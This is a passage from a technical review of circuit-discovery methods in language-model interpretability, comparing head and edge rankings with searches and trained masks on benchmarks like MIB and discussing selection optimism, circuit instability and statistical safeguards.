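Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 and added PGB-CT, their trained mask. One of their tests used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and the 44 prompts in WinoGender, a similar collection. The score is the average proportional change in the ratio between the two continuations' probabilities, so 0.2 means patching raised the ratio by 20% on average.

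| Method | 10% of heads | 20% | 30% | 40% | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Top-k selection | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.237 | 357 |
| PGB-CT | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

Greedy search scored 9% higher than the ranking when choosing 10% of the heads, and 16% higher when choosing 40%. It took almost six hours, 129 times as long as the ranking. The formula gives a similar ratio: choosing 40% of 384 heads takes about 47,000 runs per prompt, 123 times as many as the ranking needs. The trained mask reached 97% to 98% of the greedy score in less time than the ranking took.

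One head accounts for most of these scores. Yan and colleagues report that the best single head in GPT-2 medium scores 0.189. The other 37 heads in the top 10% of the ranking therefore add only 0.002, while the heads that greedy search adds after its first choice raise the score by 0.019. On WinoBias, the top 10% of heads scored 0.374, slightly less than the best head alone (0.377). So the ranking found the most important head but was poor at choosing heads to add to it.

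The smallest sets in the table have 38 heads, more than the hand-made IOI circuit, so these results show little about how the methods compare when a researcher wants five or ten heads.

The ranking in this comparison used exact patching, so its running time grew with the number of heads. In DistilGPT2, with 72 heads, the ranking took 0.18 minutes and the mask took 0.43. In GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads, the ranking took 29 minutes and the mask took 3.5. Attribution patching would probably have been faster than both, though its estimates might have produced a different ranking. The mask also has two penalty strengths, which Yan and colleagues chose with a grid search, so a researcher with a new task may need several training runs.

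### When the ranking wins, and when a high score is suspicious

The results were less regular in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads:

| Data and method | 10% of heads | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGender, top-k selection | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.400 | 0.366 |
| WinoGender, PGB-CT | 0.366 | 0.444 | 0.477 | 2.449 |
| WinoBias, top-k selection | 0.279 | 0.358 | 0.386 | 0.415 |
| WinoBias, PGB-CT | 0.752 | 1.007 | 1.766 | 2.747 |

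On WinoGender, the top 10% of heads in the ranking scored higher than the mask's set of the same size, and slightly higher than its set of twice the size, so the mask search did not find the best set available. The ranking's score fell as its sets grew, which makes the smallest of the four the best choice here.

On WinoBias, the ranking's top 10% of heads scored lower than the best of 1,000 random sets of the same size, which scored 0.322. Although this model also produced one of the best results for ranking, this result is among the worst.

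The score has no upper limit, which helps explain PGB-CT's jump from 0.477 to 2.449. The lack of a limit is more obvious with neurons, which Yan and colleagues tested on prompts like "The nurse said that", patching in values from "The man said that". With at most 5% of GPT-2 medium's 24,576 neurons chosen, the ranking scored 103 and the mask scored 68 million.

Using the same kind of data, Vig and colleagues had found that replacing the profession in the prompt with "man" or "woman" gave an average score of 116 in GPT-2 medium. The mask's neurons had an effect nearly 600,000 times as large as that of this prompt change, which they were supposed to carry. This is probably because patching only some neurons gives the model a combination of values that neither prompt produces. If this pushes the probability of one pronoun close to zero, the ratio becomes enormous.

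These scores show that PGB-CT is much better at maximising the metric, and it took about 4 minutes instead of 17 hours. Yan and colleagues also treat them as evidence that it is better at identifying critical neurons. But its set changes the answer far more than changing the prompt itself does, so the set is a poor explanation of how the model normally uses gender. The attention-head results for GPT-2 are more convincing because the scores stay in a plausible range and greedy search, which uses no gradients, reaches similar values.

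### A search can improve one measure and worsen another

Li and colleagues compared BUC with a ranking of heads by their direct contribution to the answer. Both methods chose eight heads, and the score was Q, the average of how much of the count effect the heads remove and how well they recover it. BUC was ahead in all four arrangements of the symbols Bs and Cs in the prompt:

| Arrangement | BUC's gain in Q |
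|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.006 |
| All Cs first | 0.030 |
| Alternating | 0.031 |
| Random order | 0.039 |

Only the gain for the random arrangement has a confidence interval (0.015 to 0.065), because only that arrangement has many different prompts. Each of the other three gains comes from a fixed pair of prompts.

A second comparison, in which the number of heads varied between arrangements, separates removal from recovery:

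| Arrangement | BUC: removal | Ranking: removal | BUC: recovery | Ranking: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.906 | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.960 |
| All Cs first | 0.655 | 0.704 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Alternating | 0.916 | 0.934 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| Random order | 0.866 | 0.895 | 0.823 | 0.716 |

BUC's advantage comes entirely from recovery. The ranking was better at removal in every arrangement, so a researcher looking only for heads whose loss destroys the effect would have done better with the ranking. BUC optimised the average of both scores and could give up some removal for more recovery, so this result doesn't show that joint search is bad at finding such heads.

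The choice of ranking mattered about as much as the choice between ranking and searching. Li and colleagues also ranked heads by how well patching each one alone recovered the count effect. In every arrangement, the resulting set had a lower combined removal and recovery score than the set chosen by direct contribution. With all Cs first, for example, the scores were 1.29 for individual patching, 1.35 for direct contribution and 1.41 for BUC.

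They also checked greedy search against every set within small pools of eight heads. At worst, greedy search fell short of the best set by 0.021 to 0.043, depending on the arrangement. These shortfalls are about as large as BUC's gains over the ranking. They didn't test a ranking that uses Q on the same shortlist, so some of BUC's gain may come from a better score for each head rather than from measuring heads together.

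### A shared benchmark for circuits

Studies that use different tasks and metrics are hard to compare. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues standardised the prompts, counterfactuals and scoring for four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. A private test set keeps researchers from tuning their methods to it.

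MIB scores a method at many circuit sizes. It reports CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size (higher is better), and CMD, the area between that curve and 1 (lower is better). MIB approximates the curve by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and joining the points with straight lines.

Faithfulness above 1 improves a method's CPR but worsens its CMD. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size and another's have 1.5, the second method has the better CPR (1.5 against 0.9), but the first has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.5).

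The worst plausible ranking has a CMD of about 0.75, rather than 1, and a CPR of about 0.25. Even if its circuits do nothing until they include the whole model, the straight line between the last two sizes rises from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100%. Random circuits in MIB have similar CMDs, between 0.68 and 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues tested both families of methods on edges. The mask-based method in this table is uniform gradient sampling (UGS). The last column is for a small model trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method ranks an edge from that circuit above an edge outside it.

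| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact scores | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| UGS mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The mask evaluates many edges together, but it did no better than EAP-IG on these CMD scores and worse on the multiple-choice questions. It also needed too much memory to run on Gemma or Llama. Across the benchmark, EAP-IG had the best average on both summary scores.

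Exact scores did best on IOI in GPT-2 but very badly on the other tests. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they used fewer prompts for it, and exact individual effects may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. The difference in prompts means that this is not a clean test of exact scoring. But researchers with a fixed amount of computing time often do have to choose between exact scores on a few prompts and estimates on many.

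Both summaries score a circuit by how well it works when the rest of the model is patched. They don't measure what happens when the circuit itself is patched, so MIB can't show whether a method finds backup components that are jointly necessary with the ones it keeps.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the organisers invited other researchers to compete on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from three teams on finding circuits. One team's hybrid entry averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, which trained a mask starting from EAP-IG's scores.

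Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how to choose edges from them. They used integer programming to maximise the total score, reserved places for edges with positive scores, and used bootstrapping to discard edges whose scores had an unreliable sign. For the bootstrapping, they drew ten new samples from the prompts, with repeats allowed, and scored every edge on each sample. They kept an edge only if a 95% confidence interval for its average score lay on one side of a threshold. On IOI in GPT-2, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others.

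These are some of the results on the private test set, with CMD first and CPR second:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.14 / 1.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | not entered |
| Edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 | 0.45 / 1.22 |

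The hybrid ensemble had the best CPR on all three model–task pairs it was entered for. It is the only one of these entries that includes a method trained on joint effects, but most of its scores come from ranking methods. On IOI in GPT-2, averaging the ranking methods' scores alone gave a CPR of 2.11, and training the mask from EAP-IG's scores gave 2.37, so the mask seems to have contributed more than the averaging in GPT-2. On IOI in Qwen, the averaged rankings did better, with 1.88 against 1.71 for the mask.

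The edge-selection entry had some of the best CMD scores, including 0.03 on the easier science questions in Gemma, but its improvements over the standard selection method were small. In their own comparison on the public test set, Nikankin and colleagues used integer programming with reserved places for CMD, and integer programming with bootstrapping for CPR. Each combination beat the standard method on four of six model–task pairs and did worse on the other two. CMD improved by at most 0.003 on the four pairs and worsened by as much as 0.010 on the other two.

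In their tests on validation data, using bootstrapping to remove edges with unreliable scores raised CPR on all six pairs, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 on IOI in GPT-2. Using integer programming alone to optimise the total lowered CPR on four of the six.

The entry did much worse than EAP-IG and plain EAP on the multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG and 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues don't explain this result, and Nikankin and colleagues report no experiments on Llama. One possible cause is bootstrapping, which is part of the entry's listed name. In the validation tests on Qwen, bootstrapping alone worsened CMD on multiple-choice questions from 0.14 to 0.33. Bootstrapping discards edges with uncertain signs, which may remove too many of the edges that a circuit needs to match the model. The task also has only 110 training prompts, so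 the scores may be unusually noisy.

### Removal effects in fifteen model–task pairs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether a joint method finds heads that the intact model depends on, a question MIB leaves out. They compared JuntaLearner with several rankings in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence, and tracking which object is in which box.

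They measured the removal effect for the top 1 to 25 heads, and faithfulness at the ten MIB sizes. A third measure, net, is the removal effect on the chosen task minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. Net is low if the heads are so general that removing them damages every task. For each measure, they averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small sets count more, and gave no extra credit for values above 1.

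| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact scores, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Exact scores, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With its default settings, JuntaLearner barely beats a ranking by exact signed effects. Ranking by the absolute values of those effects lowered the removal effect from 0.64 to 0.56, a difference about eight times as large as JuntaLearner's gain over the signed ranking. JuntaLearner has a much clearer advantage over the gradient estimates, EAP and EAP-IG. On average, therefore, exact measurements of single heads could also provide most of that advantage.

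A ranking can miss redundant heads and still have a large removal effect, perhaps because destroying a behaviour rarely requires finding every backup. In IOI, S-inhibition and induction heads have the highest exact noising scores, and removing them disrupts the task before the name movers and their backups can copy the right name. The averages also include tasks like subject–verb agreement, where interactions were very small in GPT-2.

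JuntaLearner's default was more reliable than exact signed scores on the net measure, with a worst result of 0.21 among the 15 pairs, compared with 0.12. EAP-IG's results show why this measure is useful. In Qwen3, its signed ranking matched the strongest methods on the removal effect in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three. It tended to choose the same heads for every task, so removing them damaged the other tasks more than the intended one.

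The tuned results are less comparable with the rest of the table because each is the best of 24 to 76 configurations for a given model–task pair and measure, while a ranking by exact scores has almost nothing to tune. Even the default settings for each model came from its median results on these five tasks.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues see the clearest evidence for joint effects within JuntaLearner. For every model and measure, starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better results than training on single heads throughout. However, they estimated these differences with a statistical model of all their training runs, and none was larger than 0.9 of its standard deviation, so each could easily be due to chance.

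### Where training becomes faster

On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, while exact scoring took 97 minutes. Across all the timed runs on this model, JuntaLearner was 4 to 7 times faster. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3, where exact scoring took only seconds to minutes, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower.

Exact scoring needs a run for every head on every prompt pair, while the number of runs JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, sets per step and prompt pairs per step. Suppose training takes 90 steps, each testing 10 sets on 20 prompt pairs. That is 18,000 combined forward and backward passes. If each takes as long as three forward runs, training takes as long as 54,000 forward runs, whatever the number of heads. Exact scoring on 200 prompt pairs takes 28,800 runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 204,800 for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.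 Training would therefore take nearly twice as long as exact scoring on GPT-2 small, but about a quarter as long on Llama-3.1-8B.

PGB-CT became faster than exact ranking somewhere between 144 and 384 heads, while JuntaLearner was still slower with Qwen3's 448. The point at which training becomes faster therefore depends on the training method and the number of prompts as well as the number of components. For a few hundred heads, exact scoring usually takes a manageable amount of compute and needs no tuning. For thousands of neurons or edges, the practical options are gradient estimates or a trained method.

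### Why MAttr wins on CPR and loses on CMD

Whether JuntaLearner or MAttr produces more faithful circuits depends on the metric. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared a single run of JuntaLearner with MAttr's published circuits on 12 model–task pairs from MIB. MAttr had the higher CPR, but JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr.

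MAttr's CMD of 0.92 is worse than the score of about 0.75 that a ranking would get if its circuits did nothing until they included the whole model. But MAttr's circuits did not fail at the tasks. Most of its advantage in CPR came from faithfulness values above 1, which CMD counts as error. If nearly all of the average distance of 0.92 is overshoot, the circuits' effect on the logit difference was almost twice the full model's.

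The two training objectives explain this difference, because MAttr's reward keeps growing when a circuit exceeds the original model, while nothing in JuntaLearner's training rewards overshooting. On the same 12 pairs, JuntaLearner was also ahead on the removal effect and the net measure under all three summaries (CPR, CMD and their logarithmic average).

JuntaLearner's developers produced these results, but some of the results favour MAttr. MAttr's circuits became faithful at smaller sizes on average, so it scored better on the logarithmic average of faithfulness, which ignores overshoot and gives more weight to small circuits. MAttr therefore has an advantage for anyone who wants a small set that can perform the task, although CMD does not show this advantage.

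CPR and CMD can also both give the better score to the less useful ranking. For subject–verb agreement in Qwen3, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two faithfulness curves. The first was high from the smallest circuits onwards, while the second stayed at zero until the circuit contained about 1% of the components and then rose above 1. The second curve had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and the better CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first scored higher on the logarithmic scale (0.76 against 0.59). CPR and CMD give circuits below 1% of the model only about 1% of the total weight, although these circuits would be the easiest for researchers to study by hand.

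## How do the selected sets overfit?

Each component's score is an average over a limited number of prompts, so it contains random error. A method that keeps the highest-scoring components favours those whose error happens to be positive. This effect, called selection optimism, makes the selected components' scores too high on average, even if every measurement is unbiased.

### How much luck a selection keeps

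Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 sets of heads that all have a true effect of 0, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the best set appears to have an effect of about 0.16. With the same measurement error, the best of 144 individual heads with no true effect would score about 0.13.

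| Useless candidates | Apparent effect of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 144 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates and is proportional to the error. Using four times as many prompts halves the error and therefore the inflation.

When several components are selected for their high scores, the chance errors in those scores add up. The ten highest scores among the 144 useless heads would average about 0.095, which suggests a total effect of 0.95. Removing those ten heads on new prompts would have an effect near 0.

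Real searches compare sets that overlap, which weakens the effect. Suppose 1,000 candidate sets share nine heads and differ only in the tenth, the heads' errors add up, and each set's total error still has a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors of any two sets then have a correlation of 0.9. Of these errors, only the tenth head's can affect which set scores highest, so the highest score is too high by about 0.05 instead of 0.16.

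But the nine shared heads may also have scored well by chance, if the search chose them on the same prompts. If errors simply add up, greedy search picks the same ten useless heads as the ranking and gets the same false total of 0.95. It has more opportunities to fit noise when joint effects have their own errors.

Feature selection for classifiers has the same problem. Reunanen (2003), in *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods*, showed that intensive wrapper searches can overfit the cross-validation scores that guide them, and that some of their reported advantages over simpler searches did not appear on independent test data. The same caution applies to comparing circuit-finding methods, which often differ by only a few per cent.

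More prompts reduce this kind of error, but a set can also depend too closely on other choices. There are four kinds of overfitting to look for:

- **The sampled prompts.** New prompts from the same templates give different components or a lower score.
- **The wording.** The components work for one way of posing the task but not for another.
- **The measurement.** The score depends on one metric or one way of ablating the rest of the model.
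- **One of several good sets.** The method returns one set, and the researcher takes it for the only one.

In the last kind, the researcher draws a wrong conclusion from the set. The set may work perfectly on new data, so this is not overfitting in the strict sense.

### New prompts from the same templates

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the sample of prompts changes. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran the whole EAP-IG discovery process on each, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

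The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

Much of the overfitting starts with noise in the scores. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the errors to about 5% and 10% of the mean. Because many edges have similar scores near the cutoff, even errors of this size are enough to change which edges enter the circuit.

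Circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped more than circuits from resampled ones, with an average index of 0.799. But the two averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, so the comparison doesn't show that wording matters less than sampling. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of 100 edges share about 89 edges.

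Some of the instability comes from the scoring method and is avoidable. Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found from each sample. Conductance, their correction to EAP-IG, gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. But Conductance's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

### New wording

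Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all across the two groups.

In one case, running a prompt through another prompt's circuit reversed the answer. The first prompt began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164. On the second prompt, the full model gave the intended verb forms 0.12 more probability than the alternatives. The second prompt's own circuit reduced this difference to 0.07, and the first prompt's circuit changed it to −0.22.

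In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this kind of transfer more systematically. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then tested each circuit on the other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

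Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One of the large losses was on a task that lists objects and their boxes, then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

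Most circuit studies average scores over a whole dataset, which assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way. Rai and colleagues showed what happens when this is false by mixing arithmetic with the box task. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits limited to 5% of the edges:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on the box task |
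|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's edges suggest that it combines two mechanisms, but its faithfulness does not, because the circuit works on both tasks. About 28% of its edges appear in both single-task circuits, 55% only in the boxes circuit, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues propose first clustering the prompts by their edge scores, then finding a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, since similar scores do not prove that the model uses the same mechanism.

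These three studies all used attribution scores. For searches, there is some evidence from BUC, the greedy method for finding heads that respond to symbol counts. When Li and colleagues kept the selected heads fixed and reworded the final cue in the prompt, ablating the heads still removed between 64% and 93% of the count effect. The results did not always hold when the order of the symbols changed. When they moved sets of eight heads from one ordering to another, the recovery score ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84, where a negative score means that patching left the model further from the target than not patching.

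### New metrics and ablation methods

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores can change a lot after apparently minor changes to the ablation method. They argue that the ablation helps define the task a circuit has to perform, so the score partly reflects the researcher's choices.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, reported an extreme case in which circuits found by activation patching often performed close to chance when run in isolation, while the rest of the model performed adequately without them. They were proposing a rival method that trains masks, so they had a reason to look for such failures.

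Méloux and colleagues later measured this sensitivity by running seven versions of gradient attribution on the same data in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying the estimator, the way of averaging scores and the replacement values. On the task of completing a range of years, one version gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, but they shared only three edges. On IOI, two of the circuits shared only one edge. That result is less informative because the IOI circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

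A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges the evaluation keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, with a looser one, which keeps every edge that leaves a unit if the circuit includes at least one of them. The looser evaluation raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it restores many edges that the search had removed.

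Searches and masks can overfit because they optimise the measurement directly. MAttr's overshooting circuits and the very large gender-bias scores of PGB-CT's neurons are both examples. Rankings don't adjust a whole set to increase its score, but they still depend on the choice of metric and replacement values.

A bad faithfulness score doesn't always mean the circuit is bad. Miller and colleagues noticed that a circuit can be faithful on average and far off on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues traced most of the extreme values to the formula, which divides the circuit's effect by the full model's. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, faithfulness is 11, although the two effects differ by only 0.1. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing.

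However, that solution can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the full model's effects on two prompts are 1 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 0.9 and 0.11. Both totals are 1.01, so the pooled faithfulness is exactly 1, even though the circuit is wrong by 0.1 on each prompt. Also reporting the average absolute difference would reveal these errors.

### Several sets that work equally well

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran each circuit by itself. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

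The count of 85 somewhat overstates the ambiguity, because circuits did not have to be minimal, so a working circuit with one useless edge added could count as another. But more than one explanation remained even when only the smallest circuits were considered. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, possibly because they had less spare capacity. This is some reason to expect less ambiguity in a language model, which has to perform many tasks, although backups increase ambiguity by making several sets sufficient.

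Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in five language models, from Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, using the task of continuing a repeated sequence. They ran ACDC separately on common and rare tokens, with three runs for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits across the five models.

The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the edges specific to one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70M parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the differences that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism. Repeated runs within the same band also gave different edges, so a search can be as unstable as a ranking.

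Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tried their procedure on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and the procedure detected the difference in those six. In the Pythia experiments, it could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, so it may have missed smaller differences.

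This seems to conflict with the results of Rai and colleagues, whose circuits often failed on other variants of the same task, but the two studies changed the prompts in different ways. Replacing common tokens with rare ones leaves the structure of a prompt intact, while asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require different steps. The studies also used different methods, ACDC in one and EAP-IG in the other.

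Both studies suggest that overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. In Rai and colleagues' results, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred neither way. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a more direct test.

### Random networks

Researchers can also check a method by applying it to a model in which there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks.

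Its own demonstration used a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several of the network's internal measurements correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on its activations did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The classifier's result is harder to rule out because its accuracy is real, and only a comparison with a random network shows that this accuracy is not evidence of what the model learned in training.

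For circuits, the paper cites exhaustive studies of toy models, which found many incompatible explanations even in random networks. Indirect evidence about trained masks comes from work on "supermasks", which *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) reviews. A supermask keeps some of the weights in an untrained network and sets the rest to zero. The remaining subnetwork can perform a task even though its weights were never trained, so a flexible enough mask can create a behaviour instead of finding it. But a mask over 144 heads has far fewer options than a supermask, which chooses among individual weights.

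A direct test would train the same mask on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the scores on new prompts. The comparison should use the raw logit difference, because faithfulness divides by the network's behaviour, and a random network has almost none. A second test would keep the trained model but randomly swap the right and wrong answers in the selection prompts. If the mask still scored well on those prompts, it would have enough freedom to fit noise.

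Random weights are only one possible comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting a single block of the network or using a checkpoint from early in training. Resetting one block could test whether a circuit depends on what that block has learned, and an early checkpoint could show whether the circuit appears before the model can do the task.

### Random sets and hypothesis tests

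It takes less work to compare the chosen set with random sets from the same model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into a formal test, which asks whether a circuit is more faithful than a given share of random circuits. They also designed three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
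- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing a random edge that the researchers have just added to it.

The minimality test covers many edges, so Shi and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of edges. With 100 edges and an overall rate of 5%, they test each edge at 0.05%. Without this correction, they would often declare a useful edge unnecessary by chance.

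Of six published circuits, the two from models with hand-written programs passed all three strict tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the circuit for Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and for completing a range of years passed none. The circuits found in trained models were still far better than random ones. A small flaw can make a circuit fail a strict test, so the failures show that these circuits are incomplete or contain unnecessary edges, not that they are worthless.

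The number of random circuits limits what we can conclude from the comparison. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied the test of Shi and colleagues with ten repeats. A circuit that beats 80% of all random circuits would beat all ten in a sample about 11% of the time, so ten comparisons can't reliably distinguish it from one that beats 95%.

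Another problem is selection optimism, where a set scores well on the prompts used to choose it partly by chance. Even if 1,000 sets are all useless, the best of them can look good on those prompts. A fair comparison with random sets therefore needs either new prompts or the best of as many random sets as the method tried. Yan and colleagues did something close to the second when they compared PGB-CT with the best of 1,000 random sets.

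### Damage to other tasks

A set can pass all of these tests and still reveal little about the task, because some components are necessary for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the top 10% of components by attribution score, then kept those selected for at least half of the prompts. They removed this set and measured the damage on 200 separate prompts. As a control, they removed random sets with the same number of heads and MLP layers.

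| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each prompt's circuit that the common set covers (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, with RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage to the circuit's own task (EAP-IG) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, with RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The extra damage is how much accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when the circuits of the other five tasks are removed. With heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG selected nearly the same components for every prompt, and removing them usually did more damage than removing random sets. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few of the neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

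The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. For heads and MLP layers, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A set may therefore stay the same on new prompts because the scoring method tends to select those components whatever the task, or because every task uses them.

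### What each safeguard can detect

No single check covers all of these problems:

| Safeguard | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for selection and evaluation | Luck in the selection prompts | Dependence on a template that both groups share |
| New templates | Components that serve only one wording | Dependence on the metric or ablation method |
| Random sets with the same size and layers | Damage that any similar set would do | Components that every task needs |
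| Bootstrapped signs | Edges that help in some samples and harm in others | Edges with a steady sign in only one template |
| A third group of prompts for tuning | Settings that happen to suit the test prompts | Anything that all three groups have in common |
| Damage to other tasks | General-purpose components | Other sets that would work equally well |

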